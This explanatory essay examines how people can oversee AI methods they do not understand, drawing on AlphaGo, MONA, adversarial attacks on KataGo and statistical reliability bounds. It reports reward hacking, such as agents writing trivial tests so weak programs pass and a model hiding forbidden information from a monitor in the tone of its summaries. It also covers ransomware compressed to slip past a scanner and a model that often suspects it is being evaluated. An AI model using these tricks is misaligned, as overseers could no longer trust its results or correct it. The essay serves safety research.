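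Connie Rosati raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. First, she argues that a person may not care what her advisor wants. The advisor needs empathy to grasp how much it hurts the person's friends when she points out their faults, but a person without empathy may care as little about the advisor's wishes as someone who hates chocolate cares about what an imaginary chocolate-lover would order. Second, an advisor who could fully appreciate very different lives would have no settled personality on which to base a preference among them. Norlin doesn't think Rosati proves that such an advisor is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to full information, and that she might accept an advisor who knows as much as the person is capable of knowing.

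Many of these difficulties matter less when people are approving methods. An overseer can judge a Go move such as a shoulder hit without living a different life. The overseer also doesn't need a perfect definition of what is good, since a reasonably accurate estimate would be useful. *Against utilitarianism*, another LessWrong essay, argues that Sobel's case fails if the ideal judge is allowed to make some errors.

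The problem of conflicting advice remains. Horne (2022) argues in *Too many cooks* that idealizing a person produces too many ideal selves to settle what she ought to do. A professional who studies with engines for five years and one who studies with human masters for five years both know more than before, but they may disagree about a move. The essay on ideal advisors considers letting many versions of a person vote and bargain, as in a parliament, but somebody would still have to choose which versions take part.

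*Against utilitarianism* quotes David Enoch, who asks why anyone should idealize a judge. People keep a watch's battery charged because they want its reading to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and there would be no reason to maintain the watch. Idealizing a judge therefore makes most sense when there is an independent fact to get right. In Go, whether a move improves a player's prospects is such a fact. Approval of a method in medicine or government also depends on which risks and side effects are acceptable. If people's attitudes determine that, it is harder to say which changes would improve the judge.

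### Whether hypothetical approval gives permission

An AI system that correctly predicts what an overseer would approve might still not have permission to act. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about John Rawls's argument for two principles of justice. Rawls had argued that people would agree to these principles if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

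Suppose two people are playing poker and find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first might say that the other would surely have agreed before the game to abandon a hand if the deck was short. Dworkin thinks this is only a way of saying that the rule is fair, and that the hypothetical agreement adds nothing to the argument. In another example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know it was valuable. He learns its value on Tuesday, and it would be unfair to make him sell at that price on Wednesday.

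Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding can justify a transfusion by saying that the man would have agreed to it. The man loses nothing by not being consulted, because he was already disposed to agree at the time.

An AI system that predicts approval from an overseer it could easily ask is in a weaker position than the doctor. If the overseer would reject the method today and accept it only after years of study, she does not want it now. Her predicted approval may still be good evidence about the method. As in the poker game, though, the reasons she would discover are what would justify the method, and someone has to be able to state and examine them.

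In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, addressed this problem on a much larger scale. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and he would ask for it as soon as someone told him where the diamond was.

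Yudkowsky calls this a short distance, because Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, Fred would find the conclusion obvious only after long education and argument. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Move 37 was at least a medium distance from the professionals watching in Seoul. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people are unreliable at it and too inclined to meddle in each other's lives. He thinks other precautions apply to AI.

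One of these precautions is to treat approval and disapproval differently. Yudkowsky would fairly easily block an action based on predictions about people's distant future selves, but would demand much stronger evidence before using those predictions to justify something that people today can't understand. If those selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for some incomprehensible reason, that may justify protecting existing cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with cheesecake. An overseer who followed this rule would reject many methods like move 37, but she would be less exposed to errors in the predictions.

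### When the AI predicts the approval

Actual approval is easy to observe, but the people giving it may not understand what they are approving. Idealized approval is better informed but has to be predicted, and in Christiano's design the AI, Arthur, makes that prediction. The system being checked is then performing the human check itself, so Arthur's prediction adds no independent evidence about the method, just as approval from an overseer who simply defers would add none.

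Suppose someone had asked AlphaGo to predict whether a professional, after years of study, would approve of its move 79 in game 4. A professional who had learned enough would approve only if the move was good, so AlphaGo would have had to judge whether it was good. Its evaluation was still favourable, so it would have predicted approval for the mistake that lost it the game.

Choosing the method with the highest rating adds another danger, because that rating may be too high by mistake. Suppose Arthur greatly overestimates Hugh's rating for one method in a thousand. This will rarely matter if Arthur considers a single method, but if it compares ten thousand, about ten will have inflated ratings, and one of those may well be rated highest. Hugh's own errors have the same effect. Christiano acknowledges that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an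 agent maximising Hugh's approval might find those actions.

Christiano proposes to solve this by making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of Arthur searching for Hugh's mistakes. Christiano thinks the most important question for further research is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way, without goal-directed behaviour inside it.

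### Spot checks by people who take the time

Idealized approval becomes partly observable if people sometimes carry out the deliberation that the AI is predicting. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes a system that, whenever it needs human feedback, has a small probability, say 0.001%, of consulting a person, who may take hours to answer. Otherwise it acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. The system must not be able to tell in advance which decisions people will review.

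Christiano would not reduce the probability of review to zero, because people who never review anything forget how to do it and the system needs examples to learn from. *Humans get different counterfactuals* warns that methods relying on very rare events carry extra risks from how people behave when one happens. Christiano's scheme largely avoids these risks because one reviewer covering thousands of machines would see a few cases every day, making reviews routine for her.

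Random checks can show how often the predictions are wrong, but they are poor at catching rare errors. At Christiano's rate, people would review about ten decisions a day from a system that makes a million. If the system wrongly predicts approval once in 10,000 decisions, it makes about 100 such errors a day, and reviewers can expect to see one roughly every 1,000 days, after about 100,000 errors. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on unfamiliar methods. Move 37, for example, could have been flagged for review because AlphaGo's policy network gave it such a low probability.

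Unfamiliar methods also need more checking because past judgements are a poor guide to them. Yudkowsky (2015) illustrates this in a reply to Christiano. A person looks into ten barrels that the AI cannot see into. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth barrel, which holds white balls. The prediction was reasonable given the evidence, but the mistake is obvious to the person. Yudkowsky sees such cases as the reason to keep real people involved.

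He also worries about small omissions that add up. Suppose a person would raise some vital objection about once in every hundred rounds of instructions. A system that predicts her most likely response each time will never include the objection, even though each prediction looks reasonable on its own.

A random review may also come after the system has acted, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. For high-stakes decisions, Christiano recommends that Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult him in person even when Arthur knows what Hugh wants. Arthur will then also ask when it wrongly believes it knows.

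Christiano also suggests testing the predictions. Researchers could record the circumstances of a decision, have people deliberate about it at length, and see whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot had better predicted their conclusion. If the AI did better, the case for relying on it in similar decisions would be stronger. The test is practical when deliberation takes hours or days. For a method like move 37, which may take years to understand, the overseer would have to decide long before the result was known.

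## Allowing only methods whose merit people can foresee

An overseer who does not want to predict her own future approval can refuse methods she does not understand. She could veto proposals one at a time, but a system that learns from outcomes would still learn strange strategies, and training would reward it for getting them past her. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead build the refusal into the training, with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It rewards an AI system for each step according to how useful an overseer expects that step to be, and gives the step no credit for what happens later, so the system gains nothing from a plan whose merit the overseer can't foresee.

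### From the sum of future rewards to a single step

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Suppose an agent acts in a series of steps and *rᵢ* is its reward for step *i*. Ordinary training pushes it to choose the action at step *i* that gives the highest expected value of

*rᵢ* + γ*rᵢ₊₁* + γ²*rᵢ₊₂* + …

up to the end of the task. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and the smaller it is, the less later rewards count. In AlphaGo's self-play every reward except the last was zero, so the final win or loss gave credit to all the moves before it. A move could therefore earn credit for an advantage that appeared a hundred moves later, even if no person could have predicted it.

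A myopic agent maximises only *rᵢ*, which is the same as setting γ to zero. A Go program trained this way would learn almost nothing, since nearly every move would earn zero. MONA therefore adds a second reward. In situation *s*, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*,*a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*,*a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the ordinary immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight in them comes from the overseer's judgement of each step. Christiano's approval-directed agent had a similar aim, and the paper turns it into a training procedure that researchers can test.

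The paper's Theorem 3.1 describes how this changes the agent's incentives, using a diagram in which arrows run from each action to the states and rewards it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the choice of that action. Under ordinary training, the agent has an incentive to control the immediate state and reward and all later ones. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate state and the two rewards for the current step. The action still affects later states, but no path leads from them to a reward that counts.

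The theorem does not rule out every kind of reward hacking. The agent still has an incentive to control some rewards, including the approval, so training can teach it to win over the approver. MONA removes the reward for harmful plans whose steps each look good, but the agent can still arrive at such a plan by chance or pursue one because of goals it acquired in some other way.

### An agent that writes its own tests

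In the paper's main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, receives a programming problem in plain English, such as deciding whether a triangle is isosceles. It first writes ten test cases, each with an input and the correct output. Then it writes a program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for long code.

Another instance of the same model grades the tests. A test earns a full point if its input is allowed and its expected output is correct, and 0.3 points if only one of these is true. The score doesn't depend on whether the ten tests cover the whole problem, so the agent could hack the task in two steps, by writing ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles and then submitting a program that always answers "true".

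The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. Each problem came with ten to twenty reliable tests that played no part in the rewards. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They trained it ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using identical rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the program also counted toward the earlier step of writing the tests.

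Agents given ordinary training earned more of the measured reward but wrote worse programs. They learned to write correct but very simple tests, along with programs that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on the reliable tests. They also tried simple tests during training, but these earned no more than thorough ones in the first step, so training did not reinforce writing them.

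MONA prevented the hack even though the grader could not detect it, and this is the method's main attraction. But its rewards did not encourage thorough tests. The agents' thoroughness presumably came from the model's earlier training, so a model that already tended to write easy tests might have continued to do so.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. For example, an agent can write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. In a discussion post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues report that some of their agents did this, and that it would have been worthwhile if such programs had not been long enough to incur the length penalty.

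### Why the overseer has to judge before she sees the result

The overseer should judge a step before she sees what it led to, even though hindsight usually improves judgement. If she graded the ten tests by how well the later program did on them, easy tests would get top marks. Her approval would then reward the first step for the later outcome, and the agent would again learn to set up the hack.

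This happened in a second experiment, in which a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. Ordinary training taught it to hide forbidden information from a monitor in its summaries, while MONA did not. The researchers then changed how they computed approval. A frozen model, which no longer learned, made the decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision became the summary's approval score. The agent learned to convey the forbidden information through the tone of its summaries, the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it, and the reward hacking returned.

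The paper ranks ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer asks whether a step would help her finish the task herself. The second option is to ask whether the step would help the agent finish, without seeing what the agent does next, and the paper predicts that this will be the right choice in many cases. The third is to commission a research team or set up a prediction market on how well the step will turn out. But traders might notice the hidden information in a loan summary and bet on a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the hack. The least safe option is to carry out the whole task and assign credit from the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

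### Planning horizon and imperfect approval

The team varied how far ahead the agent planned in a small simulated world. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid and earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both boxes.

To simulate an overseer, the researchers calculated how valuable each action would be to an agent that behaved as intended. They added random noise to imitate an overseer with poorer judgement. With perfect approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, an agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, agents with the right horizon performed well without hacking.

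The researchers could find that horizon because they knew what the hack looked like. An overseer who couldn't recognise the hack would have trouble choosing the right one. Poor approval can also be worse than none, since short-sighted agents hacked more with very noisy approval than with no approval. But without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the calculated approval with learned approval. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the original team's published data, agents with ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while agents with MONA and perfect approval behaved as intended in 99.9% and never hacked. The best agent trained on the learned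 approval also never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

This result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. It is also weak evidence about how capable such agents could become, because Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and Heath ran most settings only once. With more training, the agent might learn either the task or the hack.

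There appear to be no published tests of MONA on realistic tasks. In the comments on their post, the authors said they had first tried more realistic settings but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. They expected this to be easier by 2025, but most of the team had moved on to other work.

### What refusal costs and how MONA could still exceed human performance

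Farquhar and colleagues wrote that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with their method, MONA, because the move's foresight surprised people. They thought mistakes by the systems of early 2025 could do only limited harm, so they advised developers to monitor those systems more closely instead of using MONA.

They also gave a reason why monitoring may stop working. Suppose an agent that is trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware by email, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. MONA would not teach the agent to compress the code, because an overseer would see no benefit in it, even if she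 had never thought of this trick.

Whether refusing unfamiliar methods does more good than harm depends on how often they are harmful and how much harm they do. Suppose a fraction *p* of the unfamiliar methods that score well are real discoveries, with an average benefit *B*, and the rest are exploits, with an average harm *H*. Refusing all of them is better than accepting all of them if (1 − *p*)*H* is greater than *pB*. If nine in ten are discoveries, the average exploit must do more than nine times as much harm as the average discovery does good for refusal to be better. That is implausible in Go but plausible for a system that controls a power grid. The overseer would have to estimate these quantities without being able to tell discoveries from exploits.

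An agent trained with MONA could still do better than any person, because recognising a good step is often easier than finding one. A Go professional may overlook a move but see its point when someone shows it to her. The agent can also examine far more options than a person and work much faster, and it might explain a new strategy well enough for people to approve it.

The paper also proves a more limited result. If the approval for each action exactly matches how well an expert would do if she took over afterwards, an agent that always picks the action with the highest total reward will do at least as well as the expert, because the expert's own choice is among its options. In Go, such a program would work out before every move how well a professional would do from each position it could reach, and play the move that leads to the best result.

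Even this program might have rejected move 37. The shoulder hit was valuable partly because of how AlphaGo used the stone over the next hundred moves, and a professional who took over might not have used it so well. An overseer could instead estimate how well AlphaGo itself would do after the move, but she would then need to foresee AlphaGo's later play. If she could do that perfectly, the program would do at least as well as AlphaGo. The paper also proves that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the approval for each action exactly matches how well a perfect player would do after it. The performance of a program trained with MONA therefore depends on how much the overseer can foresee.

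### Byrnes's objection that the cost may be prohibitive

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this limit could leave such systems unable to do anything important. He argues this in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, which he first wrote about a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk. A MONA co-author later confirmed that the proposal and MONA were the same idea.

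In Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision, the AI thinks while cut off from the internet and people, then proposes a step in the real world, such as sending a particular email. For a small share of proposals, auditors pause the system and judge how reasonable the step looks without carrying it out. Training uses only that judgement, and it adjusts only what the AI did since its previous step. The AI may have reached its proposal through five hours of brainstorming that nobody can follow, whereas Stuhlmüller and Byun's version calls for people to understand the reasoning steps as well.

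Byrnes agrees that the scheme solves the problem it was meant for. Without it, an AI might gain a little money or influence in ways its overseers don't notice, do better at its task because of it, and learn to do more of the same. But he objects that the auditor has to do too much. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. The question may be crucial or pointless, and an auditor who has not followed the project can't tell. Because the AI learns to propose only what she rates highly, she has to pick out a useful proposal from thousands or even a million similar ones that would achieve nothing, not just find it sensible.

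Gathering information is especially difficult. An AI developing a laser sensor might ask to buy a $225 safety standard because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The auditor can't check whether it is unsure. She can reward questions that would clear up her own confusion, but the AI may be confused about something else. Byrnes also gives move 37 as an example of an effective action that this training would rule out. He calls the downside "potentially infinite", meaning that such an AI might be unable to accomplish anything significant.

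Byrnes assumes that advanced AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as a human brain does during its lifetime, and he says his argument may not apply to systems based on language models. He also worries that he did not look hard enough for good counterarguments.

When Farquhar and colleagues discussed their paper online, other readers asked similar questions about the method's drawbacks. One asked whether an agent that uses a computer would learn actions that impress its judges but achieve nothing. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, replied that an overseer might carelessly approve a click on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page, but would then see the mistake and approve going back. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He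 thought this was safe and would prevent many simple errors.

Another reply argued that an overseer using MONA may approve a bad step, but that it is easier to fool her about the result of a task that took weeks. AI assistants could also debate the merits of each step in front of her. The commenter would tell overseers to rate a leap they can't follow below a series of steps they understand, even if the leap is correct.

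These replies make it plausible that MONA can train useful agents for tasks people already know how to do, such as booking a table, where anyone can see that a wrong click needs undoing. Byrnes is concerned with long projects in which the AI knows much more about the work than its auditor. Giving the auditor the project's history would help, but she would need time to absorb it. Shah declined to predict how an agent trained with MONA would compare with one trained on outcomes, so Byrnes's objection remains unanswered for the most capable systems.

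### Penalising unfamiliar methods instead of refusing them

A less strict rule allows an unfamiliar method if its expected benefit is large enough. Jacob, Wu and colleagues at Meta and MIT developed such a rule for games in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). They wanted programs that play well and also play like people, and were not concerned with safety. Their programs start from a network that imitates human players and gives each move *a* a probability τ(*a*). They then maximise the expected result minus a penalty for departing from those probabilities. When the penalty's weight, λ, is large, the program plays much like a person, and when λ is small, it plays the moves it estimates to be best.

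Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give a formula for the resulting choice of moves. In its simplest form, the program plays each move with a probability proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where *Q*(*a*) is its estimate of the move's value. To compare an unusual move *u* with an ordinary move *o*, divide one expression by the other. The program prefers the unusual move only if

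*Q*(*u*) − *Q*(*o*) > λ ln(τ(*o*)/τ(*u*)).

Suppose the ordinary move has a human probability of 0.3 and the unusual one has the 1 in 10,000 that Google estimated for move 37. The ordinary move is 3,000 times as likely, and the natural logarithm of 3,000 is about 8, so the unusual move has to be worth about 8λ more for the program to play both equally often. If λ is one percentage point of win probability, that is an advantage of about eight points. With an advantage of only five points, the program plays the unusual move about a twentieth as often as the ordinary one, and with ten points, it plays it about seven times as often.

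The penalty is logarithmic, so it grows slowly as moves become stranger. A one-in-a-million move would need a gain of about 12.6 points, rather than the 800 it would need if the penalty grew in proportion to the move's rarity. The choice of λ matters much more. If move 37 was two points better than the best ordinary move, the program would have preferred it only with λ below a quarter of a point, and would rarely have played it with λ at one point. With λ above 12.5 points, the program could never prefer move 37, however good it was, because no move can gain more than 100 points.

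Experiments suggest that a mild penalty for departing from human moves can reduce performance only slightly and sometimes improves it. In Go, Jacob and colleagues added search to a network that predicted professionals' moves correctly 57.8% of the time. With a suitable penalty, accuracy rose to 58.5%, and the program beat the original network in more than 85% of games. But because the original network imitated human play, the result does not show how much strength a program like AlphaGo would lose if it had to stay close to human moves.

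The benefit was clearer in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. Bakhtin and colleagues used a version without conversation, so players had to signal their intentions through their moves. Programs that learn only by playing themselves develop their own conventions and do badly with people. The researchers combined the penalty with self-play and entered two versions of their program in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Familiar moves have an extra advantage in Diplomacy that they lack in Go, because a Diplomacy player needs others to understand her moves and cooperate.

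Farquhar and colleagues object that, as a safety measure, the penalty does not directly track how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise, only how far it is from human behaviour. They add that the right strength for the penalty is hard to choose if nobody can detect the reward hacking. People also do many harmful things often enough that an imitator would give them a high probability. A hack made up of several ordinary-looking steps would therefore incur little penalty, even though MONA was designed to prevent this kind of hack.

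The rule also relies on the system's estimate of value. If the reward is flawed, an exploit can appear to be worth more than any legitimate method and outweigh the penalty. Win probability has a maximum, so a large enough λ can block any given move, but a measure such as profit has no fixed maximum, and a lucrative enough exploit could outweigh any penalty the designers chose in advance.

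## Trusting a method because of its results

An overseer who can't understand an unfamiliar method, but doesn't want to forbid it, can look at how well it has worked so far. Computational reliabilism, the view that a process justifies belief in its results if it is usually right, supports this approach but leaves open how many successes are enough. Statisticians have a simple rule for records with no failures.

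### What an unbroken record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. The approximation is good once *n* is above about 30.

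Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, a stronger version of AlphaGo played 60 online games against professionals, mostly under the name Master, and won them all. The 95% upper confidence bound on its loss rate in such games is about 3/60, or 5%, because a program that lost 5% of them would win 60 in a row less than one time in twenty.

Master's true loss rate may have been close to zero, well below the bound of one game in twenty, but 60 games are too few to show it. A program that loses one game in a hundred has about a 55% chance of winning 60 in a row. To show that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, an overseer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is impractical for most methods whose failure would be a disaster.

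The calculation assumes that trials are independent and that future cases resemble past ones. It also assumes that observers measure outcomes correctly, that any harm appears soon enough for them to count it, and that the system behaves the same whether or not people are watching.

Master's games were not fully independent, because it played only 44 different opponents and met one of them, Park Junghwan, five times. If every game against the same player were certain to end the same way, there would be only 44 independent trials, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise to 6.8%. Nearly all the games also allowed only 20 or 30 seconds a move. In Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*, the Go programmer Rémi Coulom said that a fast pace favours the computer, though he expected similar results in slow games. Master did beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked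 player, 3–0 in full-length games that May. But three wins on their own rule out only failure rates above 63%, and the 2016 version of AlphaGo had also won three in a row before its errors in game 4.

### A new method has no record of its own

Master's 60 wins are a record of the system, not of any particular method it used. In its 23rd game, Master invaded a corner very early, which was one of its innovations. None of its 22 earlier wins had tested this invasion. Even after the game, the invasion had succeeded only once, and by the formula above, a single success rules out only failure rates over 95%.

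That single success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a strong player can win despite a poor move. In two of Master's 60 games, its operator accidentally entered a different move from the one the program had chosen. Master still won both, but those wins don't show that the accidental moves were good.

A system's record is evidence about its next unfamiliar method if it has proposed many before, but the overseer should count only the unfamiliar ones. Suppose a system has made 1,000 recommendations without a failure, but experts would have done 950 of them anyway. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.3% for all the recommendations, but 6% for the 50 unfamiliar ones. Drug-safety specialists make the same adjustment when they apply the rule to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating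 safety signals*.

### Superhuman Go engines that lost to a weak player

The Go engine KataGo shows that a strong record can badly mislead when future cases differ from past ones. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, and it was far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program purely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult that copy's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

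An early adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Training another adversary against the repaired version of KataGo exposed a more serious weakness. The adversary builds a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds and captures the ring of stones KataGo has formed. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't show that it is losing until one move before the capture.

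This cyclic attack won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo's search took 4,096 steps, called visits, before each move. That many visits make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour a move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, and people can copy its attack. The researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attack as simple enough for an amateur. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

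As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness in three years of public use. Players trying to play good Go rarely create such positions. A bound calculated from KataGo's ordinary games against people would have been very low, and correct for more such games, but it would not have applied to an opponent looking for a weakness. The same problem arises whenever someone has a reason to steer a system towards the cases it handles badly.

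Other engines have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and people have since beaten several more engines with cyclic attacks. In a forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer wrote that the engines all make the same mistake in judging whether a group of stones is safe from capture. Another participant objected that nobody had examined the inside of the networks to see what they had learned. Wang and colleagues did find a few components of KataGo's network that respond quite differently when a ring is broken, which supports the developer's view without proving it. If two engines learned in the same way, the second is therefore a less independent check on an unfamiliar move than it seems.

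### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with a cyclic attack under way to start 0.08% of its training games. Later versions of KataGo beat the original adversary almost every time. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against one of these versions, the adversary won 47% of games with a slightly different cyclic attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In the first, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer to find out whether the older design caused the weakness. The older design builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, while a vision transformer can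 relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

| Engine under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any training on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more such training | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with still more | 65,536 | 56% |
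| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same engine, against a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the engines different amounts of search. More search often helped the engines. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The 91% result came from a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. All the other attacks in the table were cyclic.

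Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. But KataGo had to learn to stop each new cyclic attack separately, even though a person sees them as small variations on the old one and can stop them just as easily. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, the researchers suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same weaknesses.

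A method's record can improve while the underlying problem remains. KataGo's win rate against the original adversary rose from 3% to nearly 100%, and an overseer who kept testing it against that adversary would have concluded that the flaw was gone.

The study appeared at a major AI conference in 2025. KataGo has since added support for transformers, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computing. There appears to be no published evidence that a 2026 version withstands newly trained adversaries, and the earlier result suggests that changing the network type will not be enough. KataGo's lead over people may also be smaller than many players assumed. In 2026, the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat it 2–1 with a head start of only two stones, apparently by ordinary play.

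### Failures that observers miss or stop waiting for

A perfect record may only mean that nobody noticed the failures. When researchers claim that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly they looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

The bound can easily account for how thoroughly observers search for failures. If they notice only a fraction *d* of failures, *n* trials with no observed failure give an upper bound of about 3/(*dn*) on the failure rate. If they notice one failure in ten, 1,000 apparently clean trials give a bound of 3% instead of 0.3%. Drug-safety specialists sometimes allow for severe under-reporting; *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes multiplying the observed number of cases by up to ten. If the measure cannot detect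 an exploit at all, *d* is zero, and no number of successes gives any bound.

Even in Go, people can disagree about what to count. According to Scientific American, some reports scored one of Master's games as a tie because the opponent's internet connection had failed. Counting that game as a tie makes almost no difference to Master's bound. But if an AI system that advises a company were judged on profit, its record would look perfect even if the profits came from deceiving customers who had not yet found out.

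Delayed harm has a similar effect. Suppose people have used a method 1,000 times, but the harm takes a year to appear and only 100 of the uses are more than a year old. Only those 100 count, so the bound is again 3%. Go doesn't have this problem because every game ends within hours or days. With a method that slowly damages a power grid or a patient's kidneys, people can quickly accumulate many uses but few informative ones.

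### Systems that recognise a test

A Go engine chooses its moves from the position on the board, so it plays the same way whether or not a game is a test. A language model works from text, which often contains signs that a situation is artificial. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

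In the worst case, a model would behave well whenever it suspected a test and might behave badly otherwise. If it suspected a test in 96% of 1,000 trials, only the other 40 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If there were no failures in those 40, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 7.5% instead of 0.3%.

The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 is such a model, since a model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behavior. Even if suspicion does change its behavior, the record is misleading only if the model suspects a test more often during testing than in ordinary use.

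cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that outsiders can't tell how large this effect is. Anthropic examined the model's internal states during its own automated tests. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

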